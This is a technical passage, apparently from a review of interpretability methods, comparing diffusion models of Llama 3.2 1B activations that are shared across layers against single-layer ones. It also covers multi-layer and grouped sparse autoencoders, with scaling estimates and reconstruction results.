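The formula gives a loss of 0.76 for the largest GLP, which used about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and 0.85 for the smallest, which used about $3 \times 10^{18}$. A network that treated every coordinate as an independent draw from a normal distribution could at best reach a loss of $1/((1-t)^2 + t^2)$ at noise level $t$, which averages to $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, over all noise levels. By this comparison, even the smallest GLP has learned a great deal about how the coordinates depend on each other.

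The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Even a perfect model would make errors in predicting the velocity, because noise hides part of every activation, so the constant doesn't mean that GLP would always fall short of the true distribution. More compute can reduce only the gap between the loss and this constant, and each halving of the gap takes about 60 times as much compute. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single A100 graphics processor, so a run with 60 times as much compute would take about 11 months on the same hardware.

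Lower loss also went with better steering and better predictions from single units, so Luo and colleagues can use the loss to estimate how useful a GLP will be before testing it on either task. Hinjos and Urcelay found a similar trend in the smaller of their two protein models. They trained GLPs of four depths on 100 million or 500 million activations, and the losses of all eight runs fell on a single curve when plotted against compute. It made little difference whether the compute went into a larger network or more data.

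The constants in Luo and colleagues' formula describe one layer of one source model. The remaining loss of 0.52 depends on how much structure the activations have, which may differ at another layer, so there is no reason to expect the same value for a mixture of 16 layers.

### Adding the layer number

Luo and colleagues cover all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B with one network by training it on activations from every layer and giving it the layer number as an extra input. GLP already converts the noise level $t$ into a vector, from which it computes the multipliers in each block. The shared model also converts the layer number $\ell$ into a vector and adds it to the noise-level vector, so the multipliers $m(t)$ become $m(t, \ell)$. The rest of the network stays the same.

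The code for the layer is sinusoidal, which means that it consists of sines and cosines of the layer number at several frequencies:

$$s(\ell) = \big(\sin\omega_1\ell,\ \cos\omega_1\ell,\ \sin\omega_2\ell,\ \cos\omega_2\ell,\ \ldots\big).$$

The codes for adjacent layers have similar values at the low frequencies, and the overall similarity between two codes depends only on how far apart their layers are. This suits gradual drift in representations, since the network can start by treating neighbouring layers in much the same way. It is less suited to sudden changes, such as those at the last layer, where the network has to learn very different multipliers for two similar codes.

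All the layers share the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, which contain most of the parameters, and only the multipliers differ between layers. A multiplier of zero switches a unit off, because SiLU of zero is zero. A GLP with 12 blocks can therefore use some of its 98,304 internal units at every layer, some only at early layers and some only at late ones.

The multipliers cannot change the direction that a unit responds to. If the direction for "this text is in French" changes between layers 5 and 12, a unit that detects it at layer 5 will miss it at layer 12, whatever its multiplier. The network would need a separate unit for each layer, or earlier blocks that convert one direction into the other. Either solution takes up capacity that a single-layer GLP could use for something else. A separate linear map for each layer, like those of the tuned lens, could handle the change directly, but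 would add millions of parameters, while the sinusoidal code adds none.

The layer number is most useful when there is a lot of noise. At low noise, the network can often infer the layer from the activation itself, provided the layers look different. At high noise it cannot, and a pooled model has to average its prediction over all the layers the mixture might have come from:

$$u(z_t, t) = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid z_t)\,u_\ell(z_t, t),$$

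where $u_\ell$ is the best prediction for layer $\ell$. When a pooled model generates an activation, its first steps lead toward the average of all 16 layers, and only later steps settle on one of them. A layer-conditioned model can head for the right layer from the first step. It also lets the user choose which layer to generate.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, condition a flow-matching model on the layer in a different way. Their model also receives the token's position and a description of the desired behaviour, such as "Be helpful", so it learns

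$$p(x \mid \text{description}, \ell, i),$$

where $i$ is the position. Instead of a sinusoidal code, it has a learned vector for each layer. Training can make these vectors as similar or as different as the data require, so a sudden change between neighbouring layers poses no special difficulty. On the other hand, the vectors do not start out with any information about which layers are close together.

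Shi and colleagues steer the source model by moving an activation part of the way toward noise under a description of the original text, then removing the noise under a description of the text they want. They trained one flow model for each of three source models, including the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B. Their main experiments measure how well the flow models steer and classify text. These experiments show that a single flow model with layer information can be useful for steering, but they don't show how closely it matches the distribution of activations at each layer.

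They classify an activation by reconstructing it under several candidate descriptions and choosing the one that gives the smallest error. If researchers did the same with layer numbers in a layer-conditioned GLP, they could check whether the network uses the layer number and which layers it confuses.

### One scale for every layer, or one for each

Luo and colleagues do not state how they standardise the activations for the shared model. Their published pseudocode uses one stored mean and standard deviation, but it describes the single-layer version. For 16 layers, they could have computed separate values for each layer or one set for all of them. This choice determines how much noise each layer effectively receives.

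Suppose a source model has two equally common layers, both with a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 10. The pooled variance is $(1 + 100)/2 = 50.5$, so the pooled standard deviation is 7.11. Dividing by it gives the layers standard deviations of 0.14 and 1.41. For a layer with scaled standard deviation $s$, the ratio of signal to noise, in terms of variance, is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(1-t)^2 s^2}{t^2}.$$

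At $t = 0.5$ the ratio is about 0.02 for the first layer and 2 for the second. Scaling each layer separately would make it 1 for both.

This would make repair behave very differently at the two layers. For the layer with small activations, a noise level of 0.5 under pooled scaling is equivalent to 0.88 under separate scaling, so repair would erase almost all of the original activation, including the change that steering was meant to make. For the layer with large activations, the equivalent noise level is 0.42, so repair would be slightly weaker than intended. A user who noticed the problem could compensate by choosing a different starting noise level for each layer.

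Pooled scaling would also hurt training, because the network learns most from mixtures in which neither the data nor the noise overwhelms the other. If we take these to be mixtures with a data-to-noise ratio between 0.1 and 10, they make up 52% of training examples under separate scaling. Under pooled scaling, they make up 51% for the layer with large activations but only 27% for the other layer.

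The layers would also count unequally in the loss. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest possible loss at a layer, averaged over all noise levels, is $\pi s/2$. This is 0.22 for the first layer and 2.21 for the second, so the second would account for about 91% of the total. That is less than the 99% in the reconstruction example, but still enough to draw most of the network's capacity toward the layers with the longest activations.

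The layer number would help with some of this, because a network that receives both $t$ and $\ell$ can learn that the same noise level hides more of the activation at one layer than at another. But adding the layer number would not change how many useful training examples each layer provides or how much each layer contributes to the loss.

The problem would be milder in the middle of the network. Suppose the standard deviation grows by a constant factor per layer, from 1 at the first of 16 layers to 10 at the last. At $t = 0.5$, pooled scaling would give a ratio of 0.04 at the first layer, 0.37 at layer 7 (counting from 0) and 4.3 at the last. Testing the shared model only at layer 7 would miss the worst effects, which would appear at the first layers.

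Scaling each layer separately avoids all of this. It only requires storing a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 2,048 coordinates at each of the 16 layers, or 65,536 numbers in total. Users of a layer-conditioned model already supply the layer number, so they would need no extra information to apply the scaling. If Luo and colleagues used pooled scaling instead, any loss in quality in their shared model could come partly from the scaling rather than from sharing one model across layers.

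## What the shared diffusion model loses and saves

Luo and colleagues compared their shared GLP with a single-layer GLP at layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. The shared model generated somewhat less realistic activations, with an FD of 0.66 against 0.55. This is a small loss for covering 16 layers instead of one, but only if the shared model does about as well at the other 15 layers and did not need far more training. Luo and colleagues do not report results for those layers, the size of the shared model, or how many activations they trained it on.

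### The comparison at layer 7

The single-layer GLP in this comparison has 12 blocks and 1.7 billion parameters. Comparing the two models' training losses would be misleading because the shared model's loss is averaged over 16 layers, some of which may be harder to predict than others. Luo and colleagues therefore tested both models only on activations from layer 7. This favours the single-layer model, which was trained on no other layer.

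The single-layer model is 0.33 above the floor of 0.22 and the shared model is 0.44 above it, so sharing increased the avoidable part of the distance by a third. Both models still do far better than the SAE, which scored 1.99.

The smaller single-layer GLPs are a more useful comparison. The one with 0.9 billion parameters scored 0.61 and the one with 0.5 billion scored 0.68, so the shared model's score falls between theirs. At layer 7, sharing therefore reduced quality about as much as shrinking a single-layer model from 1.7 billion parameters to between 0.5 and 0.9 billion.

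Luo and colleagues report one FD for each model, without error bars. The difference of 0.11 is probably real, since it is nearly as large as the improvement from 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (0.13). The shared model's position between the two smaller models is less certain, because its 0.02 advantage over the smallest GLP could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also compare the two models on training loss, steering and probing as compute increases. In the steering test, they add a vector for positive sentiment to the source model's activations and repair them with GLP as the model continues each of 100 neutral text openings by up to 20 tokens. Another language model then rates the sentiment and fluency of each continuation from 0 to 2. For probing, they reuse their 113 yes-or-no questions. They present these three results as curves and give a number only for FD.

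If the shared model follows the same relation between loss and test scores as the single-layer GLPs, a slightly higher loss at layer 7 should make it only slightly worse at steering and probing. But probing could behave differently, because a unit that has to be useful at several layers might respond to a more general concept than a unit in a single-layer model, or to a mix of unrelated concepts.

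### How much training went into the shared model

The disadvantage of sharing can also be measured in compute. If, for example, the shared model needs four times as much compute as a single-layer model to do equally well at layer 7, the exchange rate between them is 4. Luo and colleagues plot this rate over the course of training but do not state a value.

At an exchange rate of 1, training on the other 15 layers would be just as useful for layer 7 as training on layer 7 itself. At a rate of 16, sharing would save no compute, because one shared model would cost as much as 16 separate models of the same quality. Above 16, it would be cheaper to train the separate models. (This assumes that the rate is the same at every layer.)

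A large enough layer-conditioned network could represent every layer's distribution exactly, so sharing does not raise the lowest loss that a GLP could eventually reach at layer 7, but reaching it takes more compute. If the shared model needs a constant multiple of the compute a single-layer model uses, it can always catch up by training longer. If that multiple rises as training continues, it would mean that the network is running out of capacity to model 16 layers, and a larger network would help more than longer training.

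FD gives a rough estimate of the rate. All the single-layer GLPs trained on one billion activations, so their compute is proportional to their size. The two whose FD is closest to the shared model's used about $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If the shared model also has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on one billion activations in total, it used about $10^{19}$ operations, which gives an exchange rate between 1.9 and 3.4. If it trained on one billion activations *from each layer*, it used 16 times as much compute, which gives a rate between 30 and 54. Sharing would save a lot of compute in the first case and waste a lot in the second.

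The first case is more likely, because Luo and colleagues report that their longest training run took only 5.6 days. Judging by its compute, the single-layer GLP with 1.7 billion parameters should have taken about 2.9 days to train, so training a network of that size on 16 times as many activations would have taken about a month and a half. However, the 5.6-day figure comes from their description of the single-layer models and may not cover the shared one.

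### What to expect if the layers had nothing in common

An exchange rate of 2 or 3 is impressive only if unrelated layers would have produced a much higher one. The scaling law for single-layer GLPs gives an idea of what to expect. The figures below are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the law applies to shared models.

According to the law, the distance between the loss and its minimum of 0.52 shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.169}$. A single-layer GLP with 1.7 billion parameters should reach a loss of about 0.79, or 0.27 above the minimum. Now suppose that a shared model uses the same compute but nothing it learns at one layer helps at another. Only a sixteenth of the compute would then count toward layer 7, and the gap would grow by a factor of

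$$16^{0.169} \approx 1.6,$$

which gives a loss of 0.95.

Even this estimate is too optimistic if the layers share nothing, because it assumes layer 7 can use the whole network. If each layer needed its own units, layer 7 would have a sixteenth of the parameters and a sixteenth of the activations, so only 1/256 of the compute would go to layer 7 and the loss would be 1.20.

| Assumption | Share of compute that helps at layer 7 | Gap to the minimum, relative to a single-layer GLP | Loss at layer 7 |
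|---|---|---|---|
| All layers are interchangeable | 100% | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Exchange rate estimated from FD | 29–53% | 1.1–1.2 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Other layers' activations do not help | 6% | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| Each layer also needs its own units | 0.4% | 2.6 | 1.20 |

If the estimate from FD is right, the shared model reuses much of what it learns at one layer when it models another. The estimate assumes that the shared model trained on one billion activations in total. If it instead trained on one billion from each layer, it used as much compute as 16 full-sized single-layer GLPs and still scored worse than any one of them should at its own layer.

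Some of this reuse may also have little to do with how the transformer represents information. Any GLP has to learn to separate a signal from random noise at many noise levels, and part of what it learns might carry over between unrelated sets of vectors. To find out how much, researchers could train a GLP on activations with the same number of coordinates from 16 unrelated transformers. If its exchange rate were also about 3, the result for Llama 3.2 1B would not be evidence that its layers are alike.

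### One model or sixteen

The simplest alternative to a shared GLP is to train a separate one for each layer. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the shared model has 1.7 billion parameters. It gives two values for the shared model's training compute, one for training on one billion activations in total and one for training on one billion from each layer.

| Models used to cover 16 layers | Total parameters | Training compute (operations) | FD at layer 7 |
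|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GLPs with 3 blocks | 8 billion | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.68 |
| 16 GLPs with 6 blocks | 14 billion | $9 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.61 |
| 16 GLPs with 12 blocks | 27 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.55 |
| One shared GLP | 1.7 billion | $1 \times 10^{19}$ or $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.66 |

Sixteen separate GLPs, each the size of the shared model, would have 16 times as many parameters in total, but they would also be better at layer 7. A fairer comparison is with 16 smaller GLPs of about the same quality as the shared model, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters in total. The shared model needs between a fifth and an eighth of their storage. If it trained on one billion activations in total, it also used less compute by about the same factor.

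A researcher could use some of these savings to train a larger shared model. At an exchange rate between 1.9 and 3.4, and with the same number of activations, a shared GLP would need roughly 3 to 6 billion parameters to match the single-layer model's FD of 0.55. That is less than a quarter of the 27 billion parameters in 16 separate models. If the rate rises with scale, the shared model would need more parameters than this estimate.

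Storage is hardly a problem for Llama 3.2 1B either way. At two bytes per parameter, the 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on the 80-gigabyte processor that Luo and colleagues used. The savings matter more for larger source models. Luo and colleagues' GLP for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3.4 billion parameters, so a separate GLP for each of that model's 32 layers would take 109 billion parameters, or about 218 gigabytes.

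A shared GLP with 1.7 billion parameters needs two to three times as much compute per activation as a smaller single-layer GLP with a similar FD, because each activation passes through the whole network at every denoising step. Repair takes about 20 of these steps, so repairing every token's activation at just one layer requires nearly 30 times as much compute as running Llama 3.2 1B itself. Someone who only wants to steer at layer 7 is therefore better off with a single-layer model.

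A shared model is more attractive for work that involves several layers. A researcher who doesn't yet know where steering works best could try all 16 layers with one GLP. The shared model also has the same units at every layer, so a researcher could check whether the unit that best detects baseball at layer 7 also detects it at layer 12. Separate GLPs don't allow this comparison directly, because their units have no fixed correspondence. Luo and colleagues did not try the comparison, but they mention further work on the shared model as a possible way to find richer representations.

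### What a test at layer 7 leaves open

Layer 7 is probably one of the easiest layers for a shared model, because the model can also learn about it from similar layers on both sides. If Luo and colleagues used one scale for all the layers, that choice would also have harmed some other layers more than layer 7. The average loss in quality over all 16 layers could therefore be considerably larger than the loss at layer 7.

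Three or four more single-layer models, rather than 15, would probably be enough to find out, for example at layers 0, 3, 11 and 15. Each layer would need its own floor, because FD depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every coordinate multiplies FD by four, so a later layer whose activations have larger norms would have a higher FD even if the shared model covered it equally well.

The result also comes from only one source model. It is hard to predict how it would change for a larger model, because a shared GLP would have more layers to cover, but neighbouring layers would probably be more alike, as in the Pythia models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model would be a natural next test, since Luo and colleagues already have a single-layer GLP for it.

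Finally, they did not train a pooled version, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layer number helps. In theory, a pooled GLP has a disadvantage that no amount of compute can remove, because it has to average its predictions over the layers it cannot tell apart. This adds

$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid z_t)\,\lVert u_\ell(z_t, t) - u(z_t, t) \rVert^2$$

to its expected squared error, where $u_\ell$ is the best prediction for layer $\ell$ and $u$ is the average. The added error is zero if the network can identify the layer with certainty, or if all the layers call for the same prediction.

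This error depends on how the researchers scale the activations. With pure noise ($t = 1$), the best prediction for a layer is the noise minus that layer's mean activation, so the pooled model makes an avoidable error if the layers have different means. If the researchers standardise each layer separately, all the means are zero and this error disappears. An error can still occur at intermediate noise levels, where the best prediction depends on how the coordinates vary together. This differs between layers, and it may be impossible to determine the layer from the noisy activation.

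FD would not fairly compare a pooled GLP with the layer-conditioned one, because a user cannot choose which layer a pooled GLP generates activations for. Comparing their losses on real activations from a given layer would be better. Another test, which needs no further training, is to give the existing shared model wrong layer numbers. If its loss on layer 7 activations barely rises with layer number 6 or 8 but rises sharply with 15, the model treats neighbouring layers as nearly interchangeable and distant ones as different. Repeating this for every pair of layers would show how the representations change with depth.

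### How later work chooses its layers

Most later generative models of activations were each trained on a single layer, for reasons that have little to do with whether sharing one model across layers works. Hinjos and Urcelay trained their protein GLPs on layer 4 of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 model and layer 18 of the 650-million-parameter one. They chose these layers because an earlier project, InterPLM, had already released SAEs for them, so they could compare GLPs and SAEs on the same activations.

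This choice makes some of Hinjos and Urcelay's results hard to interpret. They tested how well single units track ten continuous properties of a protein, such as its charge and molecular weight. On the smaller ESM-2 model, the best GLP units had an average correlation of 0.669 with these properties, against 0.602 for the SAE. On the larger one, GLP lost that lead, with 0.555 to the SAE's 0.569. The size of the source model could explain this, but so could the layer, because layer 18 of one network may hold different information from layer 4 of another. With a layer-conditioned GLP for the larger model, they could have repeated the test at every layer without training more diffusion models.

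Hinjos and Urcelay's attempts to steer protein structure raise a similar question. They tried to produce four kinds of structure by changing one SAE latent at layer 4 of the smaller model, then repaired the result with GLP. Only helices became consistently more common. They suggest that a helix depends mainly on amino acids close together in the sequence, while the other structures need distant ones to fit together, which is hard to achieve by editing each position separately. That is plausible, but another layer might also have worked better, and they acknowledge that using one layer per source model limits their study.

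*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trains models that read a language model's activations on a prompt and predict its average activation over the answer, before the language model writes it. One of these models uses flow matching to predict a whole distribution, since the same prompt can lead to different answers. The paper predicts activations at layer 18 for Qwen3.5-9B and layer 47 for Gemma 4 12B. He and Jiralerspong chose these layers by how accurate the predictions were on held-out prompts.

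The layer that a search like this finds for one purpose may be a poor choice for another. He and Jiralerspong point out that they chose layer 18 for its accuracy in predicting the average answer, so it may not be the best layer for predicting how much answers vary or whether an answer will contain harmful behaviour. In principle, a single layer-conditioned model could allow the search to be done with less compute. But if the model's quality varied between layers, the search might select the layer it handles best instead of the one with the most useful information.

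He and Jiralerspong also found that activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predict the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B almost as well as those models' own prompt activations do. This is only weak evidence that one network could serve several layers of the same transformer, because they trained a new predictor for each pair of models. Their result shows that the prompt activations contain similar information, but the models may represent it differently.

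UniSteer comes closest to the shared GLP. Shi and colleagues trained each of their flow models on activations from "selected layers", which they don't list. They took these activations only from the tokens of the model's response, in about 270,000 examples of text with descriptions such as "Be evil". These examples are much narrower than the general web text used to train GLP, so the two models would differ even at the same layer.

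UniSteer often steers better than methods that need a separate intervention for each behaviour. Shi and colleagues tested it on personality traits, truthfulness and specific concepts in three source models, and it had the best score in six of the nine combinations. On Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 72.0 out of 100 for expressing the requested trait, compared with 67.3 for the best alternative, but other methods did better on truthfulness and concepts. The researchers adjusted the strength of its text guidance for each benchmark and source model, so a user who cannot tune it this way might get weaker results.

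In all these steering experiments, Shi and colleagues changed activations at only one layer in the middle of the source model. For Llama 3.2 1B this was layer 7, where Luo and colleagues also compared their GLPs. Training on other layers could have helped UniSteer there by giving it more examples, or hurt it by using up capacity. They could find out by training a second flow model on layer 7 alone and repeating the steering tests.

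## One sparse autoencoder for every layer

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues covers every layer more simply than the shared GLP does. It is a single SAE trained on activations from all layers, without being given the layer number. It reconstructs activations instead of generating them, so it can't be used to judge whether an activation would be normal at a given layer. But each of its latents has a fixed direction, so researchers can see what the layers have in common by checking at which layers each latent is active. The shared GLP's FD at layer 7 does not show this.

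The usual alternative is to train a separate SAE for each layer, which takes a lot of compute and storage. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on the layers and sublayers of the Gemma 2 models. This took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Together the SAEs have over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. A shared SAE could in principle learn each recurring feature once.

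### How the multi-layer SAE works

The multi-layer SAE has the same architecture as the single-layer SAEs of Gao and colleagues. For an activation $x$ from any layer, it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b.$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, $b$ is a learned offset, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest scores to zero. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, though few of the $k$ largest are negative.

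By default, Lawson and colleagues use 64 times as many latents as an activation has coordinates and keep 32 active. For Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 coordinates, this gives 32,768 latents. The loss is FVU plus a small term meant to revive dead latents, which are those that have not been active in the last 10 million tokens. A latent counts as alive if it is active at any layer, so the SAE can keep latents that are useful at only one layer.

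The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on activations from one billion tokens of text. Each token provides one activation per layer, and the SAE treats these as unrelated examples. Every batch contains the same number of activations from each layer.

The multi-layer SAE standardises activations before encoding them. Gao and colleagues, whose code it builds on, standardise each vector separately by subtracting the average of its coordinates and scaling it to a fixed length. If the multi-layer SAE does the same, it can correct for the growth in length without knowing the layer, but it would still need some latents to represent the differences in mean activation between layers.

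Sharing one SAE across layers saves parameters but not compute. A token from a 16-layer source model provides 16 activations, and the SAE must encode and decode each of them. Training therefore takes about as much compute as training 16 single-layer SAEs on the same tokens. For Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates per activation, the multi-layer SAE has about 540 million parameters, while 16 separate SAEs of the same size would have 8.6 billion. Researchers also have 131,072 latents to interpret instead of 2.1 million.

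### Reconstruction quality

Lawson and colleagues tested their multi-layer SAEs on one million tokens and averaged the results over the layers. The last column converts the rise in loss into the geometric mean probability that the source model gives to the correct next token, as a share of its value before the rise.

| Source model | FVU | Delta LM loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
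| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.565 | 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.432 | 65% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 | 66% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.095 | 0.404 | 67% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.106 | 0.487 | 61% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 | 71% |

The FVU is about 0.1 for GPT-2 small and all the Pythia models, but two to three times as high for Gemma and Llama. Model size may explain part of the gap, since Gao and colleagues found that larger source models need more latents to reach the same error with 32 active. But the FVU hardly changes between Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b, which is 20 times larger, so size is probably not the whole explanation. The Gemma SAE was also trained on more tokens than the others, about 2.5 billion, because it was improving slowly. For Llama 3.2 3B, sharing one SAE across layers may be part of the problem, since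 many of the latents are active only at the first layer.

Even an FVU of 0.1 makes the source model's predictions considerably worse. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same problem with single-layer SAEs. Their SAEs for the residual stream had about the same FVU as those for the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps, but raised the loss more. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, while a single step contributes only a small part of it. The worse predictions in the table are therefore not necessarily caused by sharing one SAE across layers.

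More latents, or more active latents per activation, generally reduced both the FVU and the damage. In the last layer, however, errors increased again with the largest numbers of latents. Plain squared error also increased with depth, mostly because later activation vectors are longer.

### Comparison with one SAE per layer

Lawson and colleagues conclude that their multi-layer SAE performs comparably to single-layer SAEs. They trained a separate SAE on each layer of Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, with the same number of latents, and evaluated every SAE on every layer except the last. Each single-layer SAE did best on its own layer. The multi-layer SAE came close to the best single-layer SAE at each layer, and its quality varied less across layers than a single-layer SAE's did. They do not say how large a difference they would still call comparable.

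They also point out that the multi-layer SAE for Pythia-70m has an FVU similar to that of single-layer SAEs from earlier work. Those SAEs had the same number of latents but 54 to 108 active at a time instead of 32, so the multi-layer SAE does about as well with fewer active latents. However, the earlier SAEs were trained differently, so this is weaker evidence than the direct comparison.

In the direct comparison, each single-layer SAE trained on one billion activations, while the multi-layer SAE trained on one billion from each layer, or 24 billion for Pythia-410m. It therefore used about 24 times as much compute as any one single-layer SAE to reach similar quality. The equivalent of the shared GLP's exchange rate would be at most 24, and at 24 sharing saves no compute. The rate may be lower, because the multi-layer SAE may have reached this quality earlier in training.

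The comparison is better evidence about capacity. One shared set of latents did about as well as a separate set of the same size for each layer, so the separate SAEs must have been largely redundant or had more latents than they needed.

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on groups of neighbouring layers in three Pythia models, giving each SAE one billion activations however many layers it covered. The last layer always had its own SAE because its errors followed a different pattern. For the other layers, they tried every number of groups, from one group to nearly one per layer. A single SAE for all these layers had the worst FVU and did the most damage to the source model's predictions.

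To choose the groups, they defined the distance between two layers as the average angle between their activations divided by 180°, so 0.5 means perpendicular. They merged the most similar layers first. For each grouping, they took the largest distance within each group and averaged these values. SAE quality fell slowly until this average reached about 0.2, or 36°, and faster beyond it. With all layers in one group, this value was between 0.45 and 0.48, so the activations of the two least similar layers are almost perpendicular on average.

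Staying below 0.2 meant splitting the 11 layers of Pythia-160m into 6 groups, the 23 layers of Pythia-410m into 9, and the 15 layers of Pythia-1b into 6. Compared with one SAE per layer, using one per group reduced total compute by 43 to 54% and raised the FVU by about 0.015. The largest group has four layers in both Pythia-410m (layers 7 to 10, counting from 0) and Pythia-1b (layers 5 to 8), while the other groups in these models have two or three. This fits the expectation that sharing works best in the middle of the network.

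Ghilardi and colleagues also compared grouping with two alternatives that use the same compute. One divides the layers into groups of equal size, and the other keeps one SAE per layer but gives each fewer latents. Each cell shows the FVU, followed by the relative rise in the source model's loss.

| Approach | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m | Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar layers | 0.108, 6.0% | 0.138, 5.9% | 0.182, 6.4% |
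| Groups of equal size | 0.114, 5.4% | 0.145, 6.0% | 0.189, 6.6% |
| One smaller SAE per layer | 0.115, 7.4% | 0.146, 7.1% | 0.188, 8.1% |

Grouping similar layers lowered the FVU by only 3 to 6% compared with the smaller SAEs, but reduced the damage to the source model by 16 to 21%. Researchers with limited compute are therefore better off sharing an SAE between similar layers than training a smaller one for each. The FVUs in this table are not directly comparable with those of the multi-layer SAE, because Ghilardi and colleagues used 128 active latents and fewer latents in total, and they define FVU with squared distances in one place and unsquared distances in another.

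The two studies are consistent. One SAE can cover all layers about as well as separate SAEs if it trains on as many activations from each layer as the separate SAEs do. If it trains on no more activations in total than one separate SAE, its quality is worse unless it covers only similar layers.

### How reconstruction error changes with depth

A shared SAE may also do worse at some layers because those layers are harder to reconstruct, even for an SAE trained on one of them alone. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* that reconstruction becomes harder at deeper layers, and suggest that features there are more abstract and entangled. A simpler explanation is that SAEs usually have the same number of active latents at every layer, while later activations contain more information about the context.

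Collections with one SAE per layer are a natural place to look for this trend, because sharing cannot affect their errors. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, covering four places in each of its 32 layers with two sizes of SAE. They rescaled the activations at each place to the same average length, so growth in length should not affect the comparison between layers. But their formula for explained variance,

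$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

divides by the squared length of the activation instead of its squared distance from the mean. Suppose again that a layer's activations have length 10 and their mean has length 9. An SAE that always returned the mean would have an average squared error of 19, so it would appear to explain 81% of the variance. Its FVU would be 1. If the mean makes up a different share of the activation at each layer, this measure can rise or fall with depth even when the SAEs are equally good.

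FVU avoids this problem, but it doesn't always change smoothly with depth either. In Pythia-410m, Lawson and colleagues found a sharp change in FVU between the single-layer SAEs for layers 4 and 5. The angles between layers show no equally sharp break. When Ghilardi and colleagues grouped the same model's layers, layers 4 and 5 stayed together until there were eight groups. Massive activations could explain both findings, because they can change a whole layer's variance while affecting only a few tokens. Lawson and colleagues excluded special tokens but not the first position of each sequence, where massive activations often appear.

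### Where the latents are active

Since each layer adds to the existing activation, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active through the following ones. To test this, they looked at how each latent's activity is distributed over the layers. For latent $j$ and token $t$, they define

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{m} h_j(x_{t,m})},$$

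which is the share of the latent's total activity on that token that occurs at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads to more distant layers.

They compute two ratios from these variances. One measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over the layers when all tokens are taken together, relative to the spread of all latents combined:

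$$R_{\text{all tokens}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}.$$

The other measures how much of that spread is already present within a single token:

$$R_{\text{one token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

Suppose a latent in a 12-layer model is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, with equal strength. The variance of its active layer is zero for each token. Over both tokens, its mean layer is 6 and the variance is 9. If the combined activity of all latents is spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is 11.9, so the all-token ratio is 9/11.9, or 76%. The one-token ratio is 0. The table compares this latent with three others.

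| Layers at which the latent is active | All-token ratio | One-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for one token, 9 for the other | 76% | 0% |
| 3 and 9 for both tokens | 76% | 100% |
| 5, 6 and 7 for both tokens | 6% | 100% |
| 2 to 4 for one token, 8 to 10 for the other | 81% | 7% |

In the trained SAEs, the all-token ratio was between 54 and 88% and tended to be higher for larger source models. The one-token ratio was only about 1 to 10%. Most latents are therefore useful at many depths, but for any particular token they are active at only one layer or a few nearby ones. This is far from the expected pattern, since a latent that switched on at layer 3 for every token and stayed on until layer 11 would have a one-token ratio of 100%.

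Lawson and colleagues say that a latent's activity on an individual text is mostly confined to a single layer, based partly on plots for one short prompt. The one-token ratio alone is also consistent with latents that are active across a few consecutive layers, as the last row of the table shows. These runs could be longer in a deeper source model. With 24 layers and an all-token ratio of 70%, a latent could stay active for about six layers in a row and still have a one-token ratio of 10%.

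Other measures of spread are less consistent. With more latents, the all-token ratio rises, but each latent tends to be active on at least 10,000 of 10 million tokens at fewer layers, and the entropy of its distribution over layers falls. The variance depends heavily on the distance between layers, so a latent active at layers 0 and 5 counts as more spread out than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4. So it is unclear whether a larger multi-layer SAE shares more between layers or less.

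A shared SAE might also learn several copies of the same feature, each for a different layer. To look for copies, Lawson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions of all pairs of latents. They compared the results with random vectors and with artificial copies that had noise added. The latents looked much more like the random vectors, with few very similar pairs. But this test can only find copies that point in similar directions, so it would miss copies the SAE learned because a feature's direction changes between layers.

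### Translating the layers into a common basis

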